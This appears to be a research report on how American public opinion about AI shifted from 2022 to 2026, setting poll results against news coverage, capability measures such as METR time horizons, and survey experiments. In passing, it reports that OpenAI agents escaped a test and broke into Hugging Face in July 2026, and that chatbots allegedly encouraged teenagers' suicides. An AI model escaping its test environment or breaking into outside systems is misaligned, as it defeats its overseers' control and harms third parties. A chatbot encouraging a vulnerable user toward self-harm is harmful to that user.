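In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, asked people to choose between helping workers and competing globally. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 58% preferred help for people who lose their jobs to AI, even if it limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives to outcompete the rest of the world, even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. Trump's voters preferred helping workers by 50% to 24%, although Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI. Few people are likely to choose an option that includes companies profiting from layoffs, so the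 result is weak evidence of how much they value the lead itself.

Napolitan News Service (2026) found a much closer result when it asked 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 which was the bigger risk. 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation that might allow countries like China to become the world leader, and 23% weren't sure. The wording probably favours the China argument, because it includes a bad consequence of strict rules but none of weak ones. Limited regulation still led by 10 points, and Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to consider it the bigger risk (48% to 42%).

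In the same Napolitan News Service survey, 39% of respondents thought AI programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 39% thought they were bad, so unusual fondness for AI doesn't explain the close result. When Napolitan asked the same question in July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad. In June 2023, the split was almost even. Opinion became more favourable up to 2025 and then returned to about its 2023 level, as it did in Gallup's measure of harm.

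*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey question that did not mention China. In it, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development. Gallup worked on the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank set up to strengthen the United States in its competition with China. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible. But the option also included data security, so people who only wanted to protect their personal data had to choose it too.

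Fox News has asked about the choice both with and without mentioning China. The December 2025 question mentioned China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and the May 2026 question did not (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

| Poll | Cautious choice | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country building powerful AI | Outpace China as fast as possible | 50% to 23% |
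| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |
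| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Help displaced workers, even if profits suffer | Outcompete the world, even if jobs go | 58% to 20% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |

In every poll in the table, more people favored caution than staying ahead, by margins of 10 to 77 points. The margins vary mostly because the questions were worded differently, so no single margin measures how much Americans prefer safety to staying ahead.

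The two Fox questions produced nearly identical results overall, but the age pattern reversed. Voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose a careful approach over staying ahead of China, and much less likely to choose protecting the public over promoting innovation (66% compared with 88%). Competition with China seems to be a reason for speed mainly among older voters, which fits the age gap in Pew's survey.

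America's New Majority Project measured the effect of mentioning China by asking the same people twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% still preferred limits and 33% preferred allowing rapid development. Some people may have changed their answer because being asked again made them think they should. If so, the true effect is smaller than these shifts of 14 to 16 points.

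Competition from another country can be decisive when the subject is weapons. Gallup found in spring 2025 that support for the United States building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53% if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Strong support about doubled, to 25%. A rival matters more here, probably because people can easily imagine facing a weapon they don't have, while the consequences of losing a general AI race are harder to picture.

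Voters already preferred caution to racing China in June 2024, before the supposed change of mind. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, although the 2025 question mentioned American companies becoming less competitive globally rather than the US losing its lead to China. A majority in the 2025 survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and a lead over China, but put safety first when they have to choose. They seem to have done so before 2025 too, so that year's advances in AI can't have caused the preference.

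Support for pausing AI development also differs by party. In Politico's September 2026 poll, Landymore reports, Harris's voters preferred pausing to continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

### AI among the country's problems

People rank AI near the bottom of national issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of likely voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% called it the second biggest. The cost of living was first or second for 45%, political corruption for 30%, and jobs and the economy for 22%. In the same poll, 38% said AI would be more helpful for humanity and 39% said it would be more harmful, so the low ranking doesn't mean that voters expected AI to go well.

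Open-ended questions give similar results. The same month, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. Fewer than 4% named AI, while economic issues led with 29%, according to Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026). In December 2025, AP-NORC asked 1,146 adults to name up to five priorities for the government. About seven in ten named an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% healthcare. The summary in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) doesn't mention AI, even though people had room to name it after more urgent problems.

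In Blue Rose Research's early 2026 rankings, AI was 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue. This is direct evidence that AI's salience grew in 2025, though the gain may still have been small in absolute terms, since an issue that few people care about has a lot of room to rise. Worry also increased in Fox's polls. In December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. That rise is larger than the margin of error on the change, but two polls so far apart can't show whether it came in 2024 or 2025.

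The gap between how many voters fear AI and how many prioritize it is widest in *The Argument*'s poll from May and June 2026. There, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two top issues. According to Jain, 25% of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These estimates are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether people treated AI as a political priority. Most of those who ranked AI highly probably had reasons other than extinction.

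Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Another possible explanation is that many people who call extinction "likely" haven't thought about it much, or think it is centuries away. The polls don't show which explanation is right. If Jain is right, a visible disaster could quickly make AI a leading issue, but if the answers are casual, the 27% overstates how many people are ready to act on such a fear.

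Issue rankings may also miss some of the anxiety about AI. A worker who fears losing a job to AI may choose "jobs and the economy", and someone who distrusts AI companies' influence may choose "political corruption". Blue Rose Research argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, in which an elite uses new technology to make an already unfair system more unfair. The firm tests such messages for Democrats, so it has an interest in the theory. But in its March 2026 survey, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and few of them can have listed AI as a top issue.

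### Reasons people give in their own words

Open-ended questions about AI avoid this problem, because people can say what they mean by their concern. Job loss was among the top reasons for concern that Americans gave Pew in 2021, but by June 2025 the erosion of human skills and connections came first.

These results may not show that people's worries changed, because Pew asked different questions of different groups. The 2021 question went to people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the 2025 question to people who saw high risks for society. The 2025 question invites answers about society as a whole, such as people losing the ability to think for themselves, and may attract fewer about work. Even if the change is real, the top worry in 2025 concerns what happens to people who rely on AI, and it would apply to systems much weaker than the most advanced ones.

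The other surveys also don't show that worry about losing control of AI replaced worry about jobs. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, the two were level. Annenberg's list of 13 areas had no item on losing control, but the three areas rated most negatively were privacy, children's safety and jobs, where people could already associate harms with AI they use or read about. In these polls, worry about control seems to have added to many older worries without replacing any of them.

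### Data centres and electricity bills

Some anger about AI has little to do with what the technology can do. AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and often water, and many people don't want one nearby. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, adults opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, and 72% agreed with electricity costs, 64% with water use and 41% with noise. None of the reasons concerned AI itself, such as job losses or dislike of the companies, so the results don't measure how many people oppose the buildings because they oppose the technology.

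Other evidence suggests that expecting harm from AI and opposing local data centres are largely separate attitudes. Heavy users of AI expect much less harm from it than non-users do. Yet in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 60% of heavy users opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

Opposition to data centres has also grown much faster than fear of AI. Total opposition rose by 12 points between late winter and summer 2026, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Total opposition went from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 41% to 57% among people aged 65 and over, both larger changes than chance would explain. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed flat over the same months. If data centres were making people more anxious about AI in general, that share should have risen too.

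Cost appears to be a large part of the objection. In a Politico poll from early 2026, reported by Draeger, 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed one. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Before costs were mentioned, respondents were far more favourable than in Quinnipiac's poll or in Annenberg's from the same winter. One possible reason is that people's opinions of AI affected their answers more in those two polls, because Quinnipiac called it an "AI data center" and Annenberg asked after several questions about AI.

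When Politico asked what concerned people most, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss as AI improves. Ranking electricity above jobs is unusual. In Annenberg's surveys, 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 26% weren't sure, while 58% expected a negative effect on jobs. The Politico poll also asked about data centres and energy bills, which may have made people more likely to think of electricity.

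Young adults are again the most pessimistic. In Annenberg's winter survey, 53% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on utility costs, compared with 25% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults were also the most negative age group on jobs, the environment and the creative arts, so they seem to have a low opinion of AI in general. Rising bills could still be one reason their concern has grown, especially as younger people tend to have less money to spare.

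## News attention and capability jumps set against poll dates

A capability jump can turn people against AI only if they use the new system or hear about it. So before comparing polls with releases, it helps to know how much Americans were hearing about AI, and when. Opinion can also worsen for other reasons, such as rising electricity bills, even in a year when the technology barely improves.

### News stories and searches

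MarketingProfs reports that the company Everypixel searched for the term "AI" in ten years of text from the NOW Corpus, a database of online newspapers and magazines. Use of the term grew steadily from 2016 through most of 2022, then surged in late 2022 and throughout 2023. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* also dates the sharp rise in coverage to 2023. Everypixel's count includes passing mentions, and the corpus isn't limited to American outlets. The count is also little help with 2025, because the surge it describes ends with 2023.

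The subject of the stories changed at about the same time. According to The Conversation, newspaper articles that used the word "apocalypse" hardly ever mentioned AI until 2015, but in 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear weapons. Newspapers had covered fears about AI earlier, though. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage by Fast and Horvitz, who found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

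Researchers who sort articles by theme find that extinction is only one of many subjects in AI coverage. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis from Virginia Tech, sorted 300 randomly chosen articles from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* into eight themes, including work and automation, misuse and misinformation, and future risks. Competition with China wasn't one of the eight, though it may have come up under policy or the AI boom. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three prominent US dailies stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures, and that the tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

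The thesis shows that fears about jobs, disinformation and extinction all appeared in the press in 2024, when every available measure of general concern was flat or low. However, it covers only a few national newspapers, which don't represent everything Americans read and watch.

Searches are a different kind of evidence, since people search for what already interests them. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's assistant Gemini was the top trending search worldwide in 2025 and DeepSeek was sixth, while Charlie Kirk and entertainment led the American list. Google's trending lists rank terms by how sharply searches grew, so a term can rank highly even if most people never typed it. Much of the interest is also practical. Google Trends lists coding, writing and maths as the top uses for which Americans searched for the "best AI". The number of searches for AI therefore can't show how many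 people are worried about it.

Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, has a longer series on searches for AI jobs. The searches were flat for most of 2022, roughly tripled in the months after ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off until mid-2024 even though companies kept releasing new models. They surged again in mid-2024, declined late that year and rose sharply in early 2025, around the time of DeepSeek's R1. But job searches always pick up in January, and people looking for work in AI are not typical of the public.

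### How much people have heard

The most direct measure of attention is Pew's question about how much people have heard or read about AI. Kennedy and colleagues report that the share answering "a lot" rose 7 points each year, from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Over the same four readings, general concern in Pew's surveys rose 14 points between the first two and did not rise after that. If hearing more about AI were enough to make people worried, concern should have kept rising.

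In comparisons between groups, too, hearing more about AI did not go with greater concern. Men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI (53% and 41%), but women are more pessimistic about it. Adults aged 65 and over had heard the least, and in 2025 they were the most concerned age group.

Changes within age groups fit a link between hearing about AI and concern somewhat better. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of adults under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 points, to 62%, and their general concern rose by 18 points. Among those aged 65 and over, the increases were 13 and 11 points, respectively. These are only two groups, and respondents judged for themselves what counted as "a lot". What people heard may also have mattered more than how much they heard.

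### METR's time horizons

METR is a non-profit that tests how capable AI models are. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. The usual figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

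Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method. METR pays people with the right skills to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with two-hour jobs, since it should fail at half of them. Nor does it mean that the model works for two hours, because AI often finishes much faster than a person.

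Estimates from METR and its researchers show the growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at around 50 minutes. The later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. A November 2026 METR report on the skills AI would need to do AI research gives up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

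From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold per year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A forum post titled *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold per year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR gave the same doubling time in its November report.

These numbers are less exact than they look. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The original tasks were all in software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. The chart doesn't measure how convincing a fake video is or how persuasive a chatbot is to a lonely teenager.

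Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Without such a scale, we can't call one model a big leap and another a small step. On METR's chart, going from 5 minutes to 10 and going from 5 hours to 10 are both one doubling, but nobody can say that they are equal amounts of progress. So a straight line on the chart doesn't prove that progress felt steady to the people using AI.

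The chart itself probably alarmed few Americans, at least before 2026. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting it endlessly on X. It had reached general news by February 2026, when *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, from the British radio station Coast FM, reported that the latest results had turned the mood among people who follow AI "from feverish to panicked".

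### Events and the polls around them

The table sets the main events against the nearest poll results for questions that a pollster asked in the same words both times. The figures count different answers depending on the pollster: people who are more concerned than excited (Pew), expect negative effects on society (YouGov), expect more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac), or see a negative impact on society (Reuters).

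| Date | Event | Who could notice it | Readings before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The public, within months | Pew: 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022) |
| Mar–May 2023 | GPT-4; open letter calling for a pause; statement on extinction | The public | Pew: 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023) |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Investors, officials and a minority of voters | YouGov: 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025) |
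| Feb–May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and coding agents | Mostly programmers and specialists | YouGov: 40% (Mar 2025), 47% (Jun 2025) |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5; parents sue OpenAI over their teenage son's death | The public | YouGov: 47% (Jun 2025), 46% (spring 2026) |
| Oct 2025 | Statement calling for a ban on superintelligence | People who follow the news closely | YouGov: 45% (Aug 2025), 46% (spring 2026) |
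| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mostly programmers | Pew: 50% (Jun 2025), 52% (Jun 2026) |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | The public, once it was in the news | Quinnipiac: 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sep 2026) |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI's mathematics result; a researcher's resignation; calls to slow down | The public | Reuters: 36% (Aug 2026), 39% (Sep 2026) |
| Autumn 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | No later reading |

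The third column is a judgement rather than a measurement. Only two intervals, Pew's from December 2022 to August 2023 and YouGov's from March to June 2025, show a rise clearly larger than chance. The YouGov interval only just qualifies, so it makes more sense to look at YouGov's whole rise from December 2024.

### December 2022 to August 2023

ChatGPT's release did not immediately raise general concern about AI. Pew's measure of concern barely changed between late 2021 and mid-December 2022, when many people hadn't yet heard of ChatGPT. Pew's next interviews began on 31 July 2023, according to the dates in Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026), and found that concern had risen by 14 points.

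In between, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and about a week later technology leaders published their letter calling for a six-month pause. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement, signed by many of the field's best-known figures, that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to an article republished by The Living Library, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, chose "extinction" over the vaguer "existential risk" so that nobody could mistake what they meant. In June *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which is critical of such coverage, describes a press flooded with doomsday scenarios.

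This is the best case for the capability explanation. GPT-4 was a large step, and ordinary people could try ChatGPT themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* puts the task length for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at about half a minute and for GPT-4 at about five minutes.

But most of the people who became concerned in 2023 were probably reacting to something they had read, seen on television or heard from friends, rather than to their own use of chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that even in 2024, only a third of adults had ever used one. Pew also found that concern rose by 16 points among adults aged 65 and over and by 13 among those under 30, although young adults were much more likely to use chatbots.

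The extinction warnings don't explain much of the rise either, as far as polls can show. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 55% were already worried about AI as a threat to human existence, before GPT-4 or any of that spring's warnings. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction was 3 points lower in November than in early April, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. If the statement frightened people, the effect was gone within six months. In Rethink Priorities' surveys, worry rose slightly less from June 2023 to early 2025 than from April 2023 to early 2025, which suggests it grew only a little, if at all, between April and June.

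The general rise in 2023 therefore fits the wave of AI news as a whole better than any single event in it. That news included teachers' worries about cheating and the Hollywood writers' strike in May, which was partly over AI. Pew took no reading between December and the end of July, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### December 2024 to June 2025

The main evidence for the common account's date of 2025 is the rise in negative expectations in YouGov's polls, from 34% to 47%. YouGov polled more often than Pew, so the rise can be divided into shorter periods. It was 6 points between December and March, 1 point between March and April, and 6 points between April and June. Each 6-point rise is of borderline statistical significance by itself, so the overall rise can't be attributed to either half of the period.

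DeepSeek released R1 during the first step, but most registered voters still hadn't heard of the company in mid-February. R1 also didn't advance what the best systems could do. Its reported cost and country of origin surprised investors, and people who took it as a warning about China would have been worrying about the race, not about AI escaping control. Donald Trump returned to office the same month R1 came out, with several technology executives at the inauguration, and some Democrats may have thought worse of AI because they associated it with him.

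The second step followed the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the first widely used coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. The time horizon more than doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and o3 in April. This is the sort of acceleration cited in the common account, but only programmers could see much of it. In April a group of forecasters also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes and then kills humanity within a few years. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats this scenario and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the year's two main narratives of doom. But the book came out in September, after YouGov's figure had stopped rising.

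Other advances that spring were much easier to notice. In late March OpenAI gave ChatGPT a far better image generator, and cartoon versions of family photographs filled social media. In May Google released Veo 3, which made realistic video with sound. METR's chart covers neither. YouGov's respondents became more concerned about deepfakes between March and June, but concern about less face-to-face contact rose just as much, so this isn't good evidence that a visible jump mattered. On 28 May Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave his warning about entry-level jobs, but YouGov's questions on jobs showed no increase in worry a month later.

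Attention to AI grew, but not fast enough to explain the whole change in opinion. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% in August 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Even if all of those extra 7 people in every hundred had started to expect negative effects, they would explain only about half of YouGov's 13-point rise. The same calculation gives a similar result for 2023, when attention rose 7 points and concern rose 14. This estimate is rough because it compares net changes from different surveys, but most of the people who changed their minds had probably been hearing about AI for some time.

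Pew, however, found no rise over this period, and Rethink Priorities found hardly any up to April. If a capability jump did move opinion that spring, it changed expectations about AI's effects on society but not the balance of concern and excitement.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Some of the most disturbing news about AI has been about its effect on children. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. This kind of harm doesn't require a frontier model, because a chatbot can harm a vulnerable teenager by being agreeable and always available, as chatbots already were in 2023.

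The lawsuits' dates fit YouGov's rise poorly. The first lawsuit came shortly before YouGov's lowest reading, in December 2024, and the second came after the rise had ended. The dates fit Quinnipiac and Gallup better, since both recorded a clear increase between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Quinnipiac's largest increase was among Generation X, many of whom have teenagers, but Pew found that concern fell in much the same age group. Comparing parents with other adults would be a much better test.

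Children's safety online ranked second, after privacy, among the areas where Annenberg's respondents expected AI to do harm. People clearly worry about it, but this isn't evidence that the worry has grown, because Annenberg had not asked before.

Young adults, who know these products best, also think poorly of their effects on people. In June 2025, before the suit against OpenAI, 58% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 61% that it would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that by February 2026, adults under 30 were the most likely to think that AI would be bad for them personally as well as for society. These opinions seem to come from years of living with the products and would not need a new release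 to explain them, although they may have worsened because chatbots became better company.

### The summer and September of 2026

The events of 2026 should have been a strong test because so many of them involved AI capabilities. In July, many of OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR later investigated the break-in. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

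That same day Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Bode (2026) points out in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months. Days later a senior safety researcher put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

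Television took it up within a day. On 9 September a CNN correspondent told the anchors that AI might help to create bioweapons (Leeman 2026, *Jacob Ward Stuns CNN Anchors with Blunt AI Warning*). By 11 September politicians and pundits were repeating the warnings (Brothers 2026, *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World*). AI's dangers were then the top story on all three networks' evening news (Bonilla 2026, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*). Bonilla, who writes for a conservative group that monitors the media for bias, thought two of the networks were hysterical. Graham made a similar complaint in a Fox News column and noted that Trump had called the fears a "hoax" (2026, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*). Critics on the left also thought there was too much coverage, so it must have been heavy.

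Despite all this, answers to the repeated poll questions hardly changed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, expectations of harm were no higher in September than in March, and the rise in Reuters' measure was within the margin of error. The clearest sign of an effect is the rise among liberals on YouGov's question about extinction, but YouGov's earlier poll was in 2023, so the rise could have happened at any time since then.

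People may not find every advance frightening. CBS News's September poll found Americans optimistic about scientific advances in AI but concerned about jobs, and a mathematical proof is more likely to have impressed people than scared them. The break-in and the resignation were more alarming. But the proof and the resignation came on the same day, only a summer after the break-in, so a poll taken in late September measures the combined effect of all three.

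The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. SmarterArticles reports that in a YouGov survey for Yahoo News that month, 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. These figures are weak evidence of a response to the statement, because concern about AI ending the human race barely changed on YouGov's own repeated question, from 43% in June 2025 to 45% the following spring.

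### Steady progress and sudden concern

Over a longer period, the sizes of the capability jumps don't match the sizes of the changes in public concern. For each date, the table uses the longest time horizon of any model mentioned above that was available at the time.

| Period | Longest time horizon | Change in Pew's measure of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Aug 2023 | About half a minute to 5 minutes | +14 points |
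| Aug 2023 to Jun 2025 | 5 minutes to 110 minutes | −2 points |
| Jun 2025 to Jun 2026 | 110 minutes to at least 290 minutes | +2 points |

Concern rose a lot as the time horizon increased tenfold, but did not rise during the next twentyfold increase. This rules out a simple version of the capability explanation, in which people become more worried as AI improves.

A subtler version of the claim that capability jumps raise anxiety might hold up. Everyone understands the change from a computer that can't hold a conversation to one that can, but going from one-hour to two-hour programming tasks means nothing to most people. Lewis's objection allows for this, because equal steps on METR's chart needn't be equal in any other sense. Pew's question may also miss deepening worry among people who are already more concerned than excited. Other pollsters did find a rise in the last of these periods,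 when Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm went up by 11 points and Gallup's by 8.

The subtler version has its own problem, though, because it is hard to prove wrong. If only the jumps that people notice count, and we decide which ones they noticed by looking for rises in concern, any pattern in the polls will fit. We would have to say in advance which releases the public should notice. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would surely have been on that list, since OpenAI made it the standard model in ChatGPT, yet YouGov's figure was no higher in spring 2026 than in June 2025.

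The polls are also far enough apart to miss a short-lived reaction, such as a two-month scare. Pew has asked its question once a year since 2023, and YouGov published nothing comparable between August 2025 and March 2026.

### Use, news and warnings

Many more adults used chatbots in 2026 than in 2024, yet Pew's measure of concern stayed flat. If trying AI made people anxious, that measure should have risen. Young adults may be an exception, since they use AI the most and their concern has grown the most, but so have their expectations of job losses.

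News is a more plausible route, at least for 2023, when coverage rose and concern rose with it in every age group. According to Straight Arrow News, AI coverage follows announcements, usually of a new model or study, and reporters seldom return to find out whether a product worked. A jump in capability can therefore increase coverage, which can then cause concern among people who never use the product. But companies also announce small improvements with great excitement, so coverage can surge without a jump in capability.

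Felix Simon, who studies journalism at Oxford, describes a cycle that may help to explain why concern rises in steps. New technology sets off wild expectations, news coverage splits into utopian and dystopian stories, and after some months the reporting becomes more nuanced and interest fades. On this view, 2023 was the dystopian phase of the first cycle, and concern should have fallen as the coverage calmed down. It did fall in Gallup's polls and on YouGov's question about extinction, but it held steady in Pew's polls.

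The effect of insiders' warnings is the hardest to isolate, because they tend to come with a release or an incident. They may change which harm people think of more than how worried they are. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that executives' talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while the same executives get rich. In 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* called the idea of existential risk an ideological distraction, partly because the predicted behaviour had not appeared. That argument is harder to maintain since the events at Hugging Face. Polls from September 2026 don't show doomsday coverage crowding out other worries, though that was when such an effect would be expected. Human misuse of AI still worried more people than rogue agents did, and protecting workers still mattered as much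 to respondents as keeping AI under control.

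## Experiments on what changes people's views of AI

Polls alone can't show that an event caused a rise in worry, especially when several events come at once, as in September 2026. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly dividing people into groups, giving each group something different to read, watch or do, and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, they are alike on average in age, politics, work and what they already know about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the material caused the difference.

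These experiments measure only how the material affected the participants, usually a few minutes later. Outside a survey, people skip stories, distrust the source or hear the opposite from a colleague, and an effect may be gone within weeks. A weak effect is also hard to interpret. Someone who has read fifty articles about AI and jobs may hardly react to one more, either because such articles never affected them or because earlier ones already had. Researchers ran the three largest experiments below in 2024, before the rise in anxiety that the common account tries to explain, although the results appeared in 2025 or 2026.

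### Extinction headlines

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. If so, these warnings could have shifted the public's worry from jobs to runaway AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" on 10,800 people from the online platform Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

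One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

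The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

| What people rated | Survey | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
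| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

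The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average score rose by 0.28, the same as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. However, the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher score may mean only that people thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

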